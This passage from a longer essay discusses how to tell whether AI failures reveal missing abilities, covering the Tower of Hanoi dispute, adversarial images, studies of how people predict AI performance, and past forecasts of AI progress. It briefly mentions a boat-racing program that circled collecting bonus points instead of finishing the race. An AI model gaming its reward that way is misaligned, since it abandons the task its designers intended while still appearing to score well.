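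Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model can't have an ability if it gets its right answers by a nonhuman method. A model that gets sums right by a nonhuman method can still add, just as a pocket calculator can. But a model that had only stored the answers to many sums couldn't add, because it would fail on any sum it hadn't stored. This is a sensible version of the different-means claim, since it accepts any method that keeps working on new cases.

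### Matching the conditions

One of the clearest cases involves nested sentences, such as "The dogs that the neighbour who the girls like walks bark." To get the verbs right, you have to keep track of the fact that the girls like the neighbour, the neighbour walks the dogs, and the dogs bark. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback.

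Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples in their prompts to make up for this. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had tried. (Practice similarly closed the gap between people and the chimpanzee Ayumu.) The examples may have taught the models the ability instead of revealing it, but a few examples are very little to learn grammar from, and the people had help as well.

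Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that people often measure an animal or a machine against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". For instance, critics who say that neural networks need vastly more examples than children may be undercounting the children's examples. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the brain may replay those views during sleep. Buckner would count this as tens of thousands of examples rather than the one that common sense suggests.

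Critics also point to a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting bonus points instead. Buckner replies that players of the video game *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling copper statues, because each one earns a few experience points. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only machines chase points at the expense of the goal, but it doesn't show that the boat program could race. The *Fallout* players could presumably have gone back to the main game if they had wanted to, whereas nobody had shown that the program was able to complete the race.

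Whether an obstacle excuses a failure also depends on what the test is for, as counting shows. In one kind of puzzle, ABC turns into ABE, and the solver has to say what MNO turns into. Language models did at least as well as the average person on these puzzles, but got worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had run the original tests, replied that a shuffled alphabet makes the solver count positions, which language models do badly unless they can run a program. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the result. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they do it.

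A language model may miscount the r's in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", encoded as numbers that don't show their spelling. A tester can remove this obstacle by typing the letters with spaces between them, so that each letter normally becomes its own chunk. If the model then answers correctly, the splitting caused the earlier failure. If it still answers incorrectly, the trouble is probably with counting. Weak counting can excuse a failure on an analogy problem, where counting is an auxiliary demand, but not a failure here, where counting is the ability being tested.

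### A four-step test

These cases suggest a way to decide whether a failure shows a missing ability:

1. Name the ability before looking at the results.
2. Remove the suspected obstacle, without doing the task for the system.
3. See whether performance recovers.
4. Check whether the failure predicts failures on other tests of the same ability.

The first step keeps both sides from changing the question afterwards. The last step is needed because any single test may have an unnoticed quirk, which is why Kamil gave his nutcrackers several tests. No experiment can rule out every possible obstacle, as Macphail's critics found, but people who suggest a new obstacle should have to say how a tester could remove it.

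Melanie Mitchell argued in The Yale Review in June 2026 that AI researchers should borrow their controls from the study of infants and animals. Researchers in those fields spend years learning to design control experiments, a practice AI researchers have not generally adopted. Mitchell worries mostly about scores that are too high. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The four steps also work for successes if the tester removes a suspected source of help and checks whether the score falls.

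### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, set off a long argument about whether a failure shows a missing ability. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

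The models had 25 tries at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 tokens (chunks of text). It solved the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) nearly every time but began to fail at about eight disks (255 moves), and with more disks its accuracy fell to almost zero. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the models also started to write less, although they were well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop a general ability to solve problems.

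Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiment was at fault because the models understood the puzzle but had hit limits on the length of their answers. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, they nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the paper's writing.

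Solving the puzzle takes at least two abilities, finding the method and carrying it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake. The models had a method, since they could write the program for it, though they may only have remembered it because the puzzle is famous. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. So the ability in doubt is carrying out the method.

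Answer length is the first suspected obstacle, but it is a weak explanation for the failures. Lawsen allows ten tokens for each move, so eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and 64,000 would be enough for 12 disks. Lawsen admits that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models gave up early to keep their answers short. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks and found no answers that broke off. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still had difficulty at around eight disks.

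Asking for a few moves at a time makes each answer shorter, but a single wrong move still ruins the attempt. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with that problem as well. They used a fresh call to a model for every single move, and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model gets a move right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

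pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose a model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each move right. Without voting, it would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves. If each move had to win by three votes, the model would have about one chance in three of finishing without an error, and with a lead of four votes its chance would be about 99 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues solved 20 disks without an error, using fairly small models that don't reason at length.

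Performance therefore recovers when the experimenters stop errors from building up. They did part of the work by cutting the job into single moves beforehand, so the success can't be credited to the model alone. The model could make any one of the moves, but not hundreds in a row without help.

For the fourth step, Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, provide the best evidence. They gave three models some 200,000 prompts covering eight long, repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. Their theory is that small errors in how a model attends to its text add up until they cross a threshold. It has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, their formula for accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to

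accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 400. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model could go from near-perfect accuracy to almost always failing within three or four disks, with nothing special happening at any of them. The formula fitted most of the tasks well, though it failed completely on one. This makes the "collapse" look much less mysterious, and it means that failure at the Tower of Hanoi does predict failure at other long, exact tasks.

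Models don't fail at every puzzle with a long solution. In River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with someone else's partner unless their own is there too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably take 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which needs nearly 200 moves. One pair can ferry all the others over by repeating the same two moves, so there is little to keep track of. The model had far more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

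Apple's version of River Crossing was also unfair. Lawsen correctly pointed out that with a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so a model that said so would have scored zero. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and the unsolvable larger puzzles don't explain that failure.

Shojaee and colleagues found a real weakness but overstated what it showed. The models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred varied steps unaided, but that is only weak evidence about whether they could work out what the steps should be.

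### Failures that survive the controls

Another Apple study, which Mitchell describes, is harder to explain away. It added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190, but a solver who subtracts the small ones will say 185. All the models did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals.

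The original problems are the control. They use the same format and need the same arithmetic, so neither can explain the drop. A defender might still say that school problems rarely contain useless numbers, so using every number is a good rule for passing exams. A tester could check this by warning the model that some details may not matter. A fair test would also give the same problems to some schoolchildren, as Buckner would insist, and a few of them would surely subtract the five too.

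Later studies found the same weakness in other models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added between one and four irrelevant details to 60 school problems in Bengali, and the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell as more details were added. In *DAGGER* (2026), also on Bengali problems, one small model's accuracy fell from 53.7 per cent to 13.0. Reasoning models lost less, 14 to 20 points, and used about five times as many tokens. Weak Bengali alone can't explain the drops, because the problems without the extra details were in Bengali too. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) looked inside a small reasoning model and found that it had given the irrelevant words much more weight when it got a problem wrong than when it got one right.

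None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash is now well out of date. The best models now get nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions right, so they may have mostly overcome the kiwi problem too. That still needs to be tested, and the test would be inexpensive to run.

Firestone gives an older case in which explanations other than a missing ability were ruled out. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all of them did little better than chance. People need about six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network still performed at chance after a million. Fuzzy vision didn't cause the failure, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Ducklings can learn to tell same from different, so the task doesn't seem to favour humans.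 Firestone compares these networks to Nim.

### Adversarial images

Adversarial images are pictures designed to fool an image-recognition network. In a famous example that Buckner reproduces, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence after a change too slight for people to see. Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the picture, compared such networks to a Potemkin village, which looks real only from where visitors usually stand. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recount that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, also took such mistakes to show that what these networks learn is superficial.

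Firestone points out that people see the altered pictures through a screen and their own eyes, which may lose the change altogether. Elsayed and colleagues gave the networks a similar limitation by first passing the pictures through a model of the human retina. To make the networks mistake a cat for a dog, the altered picture then needed features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw it only briefly tended to call it a dog.

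Other adversarial images look like meaningless patterns, but a network may confidently label one a crossword puzzle. The network has to pick from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "some grey stripes". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same sort of list, people chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. The fixed list accounts for some of the strange answers, though people could beat chance and still disagree with the network on most images.

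Ilyas and colleagues found signs that networks use a different but consistent method. They trained networks only on adversarial images, and the networks then did well on ordinary photographs they had never seen. When they removed from the training pictures the features that made networks vulnerable, the networks did worse on ordinary photographs. The networks had evidently been using real patterns that people don't notice. Buckner suggests that similar patterns may help AI predict the shapes of proteins better than human experts can.

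Who is right again depends on the ability in question. The networks can sort ordinary photographs in their own way, but they don't always see what a person would see in a doctored picture. A consistent method can also be a bad one. Mitchell describes a network that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as cancerous if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions. That pattern was real in that collection of pictures, but it would be useless in a clinic that photographs every mole beside a ruler.

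### When an excusable failure still matters

A failure can be dangerous even if it doesn't show a missing ability. Buckner notes that a sticker on a stop sign could make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign. The people in the car are in equal danger whether the network is shallow or has a consistent method of its own.

Sometimes a user can remove the obstacle as easily as an experimenter can. Anyone who needs a Tower of Hanoi solved can ask the model for a program, so the failure doesn't matter to them. But an accountant can't strip the irrelevant details out of a client's emails before showing them to a model, because finding the relevant ones is a large part of the job. A customer mainly needs to know whether the obstacle will be there in practice, while a developer needs to know why the model fails in order to fix it. Armer was right that a plane can fly even if it can't land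 in a tree, but a pilotless plane that can't land on a runway is no use to passengers, even if it flies well and its only fault is a bad sensor.

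## Experiments on how people predict one ability from another

Most people who use a language model try it on a few tasks and guess how it would do on others, without ever running a controlled test. The fish and plane comparisons are often meant to correct the habit of expecting that whatever is easy for people will be easy for AI. Experiments show that people do have this habit, though it is weaker than when they judge one another, and that it can lead them to use AI for the wrong tasks.

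### Guessing from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured the "human generalization function", which is how a person's expectations about a model on one question change after seeing its answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

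When the two questions were paired at random, most people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore used BERT, a small language model, to pick out pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 examples. BERT learned to predict fairly well which pairs would do so. It predicted that a wrong answer changes people's minds 46 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a right answer. As would be sensible with a person, a wrong answer about chemistry makes people doubt that a model can answer questions about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't change how well they expect it to do arithmetic.

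To see how well such expectations fit real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them with this formula:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is a person's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the model will get a question right, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. α is how bad it is to trust a wrong answer relative to passing up a right one. They averaged the result over many pairs of questions and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. An α of 1 suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, while an α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure it is right before using it.

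With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, and Alpaca, a small, much weaker model, had the worst. With α at 99, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. So a more capable model can do worse on the questions people trust it with when mistakes count heavily. Vafa and colleagues think people become overconfident about larger models after a short interaction.

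The reversal is small, however, and it rests on 500 pairs of questions, with BERT's predictions used in place of people's estimates. More worrying, all eight models scored below 0.4 in the strict setting, where someone who said "fifty-fifty" to every question would have scored 0.5. People were evidently too confident about the questions the models would get wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also use an imaginary pair of models to show how a more capable model can give its user more wrong answers. The weaker model can do only arithmetic, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided among them, it will get a third wrong. The user of the weaker model asks it only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers.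 Whether that user is better off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, because the stronger model also answers more questions correctly.

### Expecting AI to struggle where people struggle

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested the habit more directly, using 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82 per cent of the problems right, and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy.

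The participants instead expected ChatGPT to get about 90 per cent of the easiest problems right and about 65 per cent of the hardest. Other participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 per cent, very close to its actual score, but the participants did not know which problems it would get wrong.

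Participants also drew the wrong lessons from examples. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one, and seeing it solve a hard problem raised them more than seeing it solve an easy one. This is the right way to reason about a person, because a pupil who can't do simple fractions probably can't do calculus either. Dreyfuss and Raux call applying it to AI "human projection".

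They then tested what projection does to people's decisions. Participants chose 60 times between giving a problem to a person and giving it to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Finally they decided who should do ten easy problems and ten hard ones. People succeeded on 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 per cent of both. The expected results were therefore:

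| Who does the problems | Easy (of 10) | Hard (of 10) | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do both kinds | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| The AI does both kinds | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People do the easy ones, the AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Someone who projects fully reasons that an AI that beats people at hard problems must be cleverer than people, and so must beat them at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove in a simple model that such a person ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing, neither of which is the best option. In this experiment, using the AI for everything meant getting 1.2 fewer problems right out of 20 than with the best option, while using it for nothing meant getting 4.3 fewer right. People who dismiss an AI because of its silly mistakes can therefore do worse than people who trust it too widely.

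In another experiment, current and expectant parents saw useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some of the answers were understandable mistakes and others were bizarre. If a user asked which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one would be a more understandable mistake than a recommendation of baby food. Afterwards, 49 per cent of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the stranger ones. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, since most of Dewey's answers were very useful. The result gives the fair-test claim some support, because a system can make a bizarre mistake and still be good at its job. But the parents were judging from failures picked for the experiment, and a bizarre failure might still mean that more failures are likely.

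*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. The expectation is reasonable when people compare models, since those that lead on one benchmark usually lead on others. It is much riskier to assume that a model that solves hard problems will also solve ones that look easy.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

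The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) dates the working paper to September 2023 and the journal version to March 2026. The experiment used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, so its results are weak evidence of what models can do now.

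The frontier is the boundary between tasks where AI helps people and tasks where it makes their work worse. It is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can fall on either side. About half of the 758 consultants in the experiment worked on up to 18 tasks in inventing and marketing a new shoe. These tasks were inside the frontier. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster than those without it. Graders scored their work about 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the others.

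The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the materials.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Persuasiveness and coherence (of 10) | Average time |
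|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

The consultants who had watched videos and read advice on how to use GPT-4 effectively did worst, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. The graders, who didn't know the right answer, found recommendations written with GPT-4 more persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

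That last result makes it hard to blame human projection alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the consultants relied on GPT-4 too much, but they may have done so because its answer was well written rather than because they expected it to be good at such cases. The experiment also had only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers had chosen so that GPT-4 would fail. It shows that misjudging the frontier can harm the work of experts even in their own field, but not how often they would misjudge it in their ordinary work.

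### How a good average can mislead

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, explains mathematically why uneven AI is hard to use well. The paper starts with a bridge whose planks rest on pylons. The pylons stand for the tasks an AI has mastered, and the planks sag more when the pylons are further apart. Half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average gap is 5 metres. But somebody crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the walk on the long gaps, so the average gap under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they need that average to be under 6 metres, they would decide to cross based on the builder's 5-metre figure, but not based on their own experience.

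In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the answers at points scattered at random. Between two known points a and b, it has to estimate, and its expected squared error at a task x is

error = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it reaches 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and 2 in a gap of length 8. Users can't see these errors because an answer doesn't show how far the task is from a known point. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Users therefore meet an average error of 1/(3λ), twice what they would calculate from the average gap.

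The benefit of using the AI on a task is 1 − error/q, where q is the error at which using the AI is no better than working without it. With λ = 1 and q = 0.25, a user who goes by the average gap expects an error of 1/6 and a gain of 1/3 of a unit per task. The actual error averages 1/3, so they lose 1/3 of a unit per task. But if they could see the error in advance and use the AI only where it helped, they would gain about 0.26 units per task.

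In this model, adding known points never increases the error anywhere. But doubling the number of points shrinks the bridge's gaps to 1 and 4 metres, and people still spend 80 per cent of the walk on the longer gaps. Gans suggests that this is why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores improve.

This conclusion assumes that the AI acquires new knowledge at random, but developers can train it to fill gaps that users have reported. A benchmark could also avoid giving the wrong average by sampling tasks in proportion to how often users meet them. Even then, a user who couldn't see the gaps would have to accept the AI's answers on every task or on none, and would lose something either way. Gans doesn't test the model on data from real users, but it fits Dreyfuss and Raux's participants well. They had the right average for ChatGPT and used what people find hard to predict which tasks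 it would get right.

### Whether the comparison people hear makes a difference

If people project because AI reminds them of a person, describing it differently might make them project less. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in their experiment with easy and hard problems. Half the participants dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo, and the other half with a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34 per cent ended up giving the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. The share who made the best choice was 55 per cent with Morgan and 73 per cent with the black box.

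Only 117 people took part in this version, and they were told that the easy problems were at grade-school level and the hard ones at high-school level. In an earlier version with 309 participants, which left this out, the black box also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice, apparently because many had misjudged which problems people find hard.

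In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had capacities such as intentions and memory. A follow-up with 604 people replicated this result and found mixed effects on how much people relied on a model's answers to factual questions.

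*From tools to thieves* (2025) examined people's own metaphors for AI. People who thought of AI as a friend, a teacher, a library or a brain tended to trust it more. But the metaphors explained only 3 per cent of the variation in trust beyond what demographics and use of AI explained, and people may choose a friendly metaphor because they already trust AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews in which AI was compared to an amplifier, a telescope and a rigged game, but these metaphors were meant to explain bias, not uneven ability.

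None of these studies tests the fish or the plane comparison, and no published experiment seems to. Researchers could easily run one by showing some participants the fish saying before they choose between a person and an AI. The saying might stop them from rejecting an AI that is good at hard problems just because it fails some easy ones. It might also lead them to excuse failures they should take seriously, such as a wrong answer to the kind of question they plan to ask.

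At best, a reminder that AI is uneven would make people less sure of their guesses. In Gans's example, it could lead the user not to use the AI, which would avoid a loss of a third of a unit per task. But it would not provide the 0.26 units the user would gain by knowing where the gaps were. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had to find the gaps by giving the AI both kinds of problem and counting how often it succeeded.

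## How earlier judgments of AI progress turned out

People have also used comparisons with nature and other machines to judge how fast AI would improve, or where it would stop. Some of these judgments are now old enough to check. For each one, it helps to know what it predicted, by when, and whether the comparison affected the prediction.

### Early optimism

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told an audience in November 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create. He wrote the talk with Allen Newell, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years. He also expected computers to prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. In 1965 he wrote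 more broadly that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, a forecast quoted in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020).

IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. According to Boston Review, progress towards the other goals largely stalled until the 2010s. In 1985 machines could do only a small part of people's work, and even now they can't do all of it.

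Simon based his forecasts on a comparison between computers and the human mind. He and Newell had asked people to think aloud while they solved logic problems, and the transcripts partly matched the steps of one of their programs. Simon took this to confirm that people solve problems mainly by searching through possibilities using rules of thumb. If he was right, the programs of the day were small versions of a human mind and mostly needed to grow.

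In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the transcripts also showed people doing something other than searching. In one, a chess player begins by noticing that his opponent's rook is undefended, and only then starts to work through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the rook by searching, because people consider fewer than 100 positions before they move. Programs that relied on search played badly, and the one that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960.

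Forecasts that made no comparison with nature could fail just as badly. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. He was extrapolating from his program's success. One reviewer thought the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed one of the program's proofs, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had published it in about AD 300.

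### The tree and the moon

Dreyfus is better known for a comparison of his own. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of papers on AI, had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

The logic is sound, because a method can bring you closer to a goal and still be unable to reach it. But the image doesn't show which methods are like climbing a tree, so Dreyfus needed a separate argument for that. He sorted intelligent activities into four groups. In his view, digital computers could handle the first two, rote association and simple formal systems such as checkers. They could make only a little progress with the third, complex formal systems such as chess, go and the harder kinds of theorem-proving, and they could not handle the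 fourth, ordinary language and everyday problems. He thought the boundary was close, and that crossing it would take an entirely different, non-digital kind of machine.

Digital computers have since passed the limit Dreyfus described. They beat the best human players at chess and then at go, where AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016, and language models now translate and hold conversations. Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's timetable, however, and his observation about chess players was sound. He thought they picked out promising moves before searching further, which is roughly what AlphaGo did with neural networks.

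Defending Dreyfus by saying that search was the tree and neural networks were the rocket makes the image useless for prediction, since people can call any method a rocket once it has worked. It also changes his claim, which was about digital computers, and neural networks run on those. In his preface to Dreyfus (1972), *What Computers Can't Do*, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger observed that Dreyfus read slow progress as a sign of an impenetrable barrier, when it might be normal for a very hard problem. The evidence in 1972 fitted both readings.

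### Fermat's last theorem as a test

Armer's essay on attitudes to intelligent machines includes the demand that a machine prove Fermat's last theorem before anyone says it can think. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Nobody proved it until Andrew Wiles did in 1994, so no human being in Armer's day would have passed either. The demand set no date, and it came from human mathematics rather than from an animal or a vehicle. It has lasted well, and Plus Magazine's *Will machine learning replace mathematicians?* uses the same theorem as an example of the deep mathematics that nobody had shown a computer could learn to do.

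AI has since become very good at mathematics, mostly in little more than a year. In July 2025, Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part of its difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the best model at the time scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent.

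On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two groups of specialists confirmed it the next day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

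*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 through 2025.

AI has now met any reasonable version of the demand, though a mathematician helped in the most famous case. It is less clear whether this shows what the critics wanted to know. A person who proved Fermat's last theorem could surely also plan a wedding, but Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could have it and still struggle to plan a wedding. Armer's picture of thinking as a continuum with many dimensions had already allowed for this, since a theorem is a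 clear milestone along only one of them.

### Animal minds and superhuman AI

Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, used animals to show how much work remained. He pointed out that even the lowest species can live and reproduce without instruction from people, which no computer could do. Language models still cannot do this, but the comparison offered no way to predict what they would do in mathematics.

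Kevin Kelly (2017), a founding editor of *Wired*, rejected the ladder of intelligence, as Hodos and Campbell had, and argued that each species has its own mix of mental abilities. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns but does poorly at other mental tasks. He concluded from this and from engineering that minds involve trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything can't match specialised ones at their own tasks. He expected hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind, none of them general-purpose, and wrote that "no one entity will do all we do better". He gave no date and said he could be wrong.

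Kelly expected AI systems to be specialists, mainly because he compared them with animals. That prediction has held up poorly so far. A single language model now writes programs, translates, drafts contracts and solves research problems in mathematics, and the models that lead on one benchmark usually lead on others.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, says that the limits on evolved minds need not apply to machines. A human brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, so more of one ability may well leave less room for another. Data centres face trade-offs too, but their owners can add computing capacity by building more of them.

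Kelly's statement that no single entity will do everything better than people do has held up, but one task at which people still lead is enough to make it true. Machines took over most heavy lifting even though, as Kelly himself points out, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task 200 years after the industrial revolution.

### Planes that never become rockets

The roboticist Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks (2020) compared deep learning, the method behind language models, to the engine that first made powered flight possible. He expected AI to change the world as much as planes did, but he compared achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the moon. He thought another hundred years of improving the same basic design would not get us there, and that we would have to invent something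 as different from deep learning as a rocket is from a plane.

Brooks says he held this belief first and then looked for an analogy to fit it, so his prediction was not based on the comparison. Kokotajlo used the same history of flight to argue that the wait might be short. Writers can choose where to stop that history to suit their argument, because it includes both the Wright brothers' success and the 66 years that then passed before anyone reached the moon.

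Brooks's essay argues that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" around human-level intelligence is. On a planet as dense as Earth but twice as wide, for example, gravity would be twice as strong and reaching orbit would take twice the speed. Because a rocket has to lift its own fuel, one that starts at 20 times its final weight on Earth would have to start at about 400 times there, which today's chemical rockets probably couldn't manage. Not knowing the depth is a good reason for uncertainty, but it also undermines Brooks's confidence that planes won't reach the moon, because someone who doesn't know where the moon is can't rule out that it is within a plane's range.

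His hundred-year forecast runs until 2120, so it hasn't failed yet, and it may be hard to judge even then. Today's leading models are still deep neural networks, but developers train them in ways that hardly anyone used on language models in 2020, and people could argue for a long time about whether that makes them planes or rockets. A commenter on the essay found a weakness that is easier to check. There is nothing of interest between Earth and the moon, but the path from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI should include many useful partial successes, and AI's work in mathematics in 2026 is one of them.

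### Moravec's paradox

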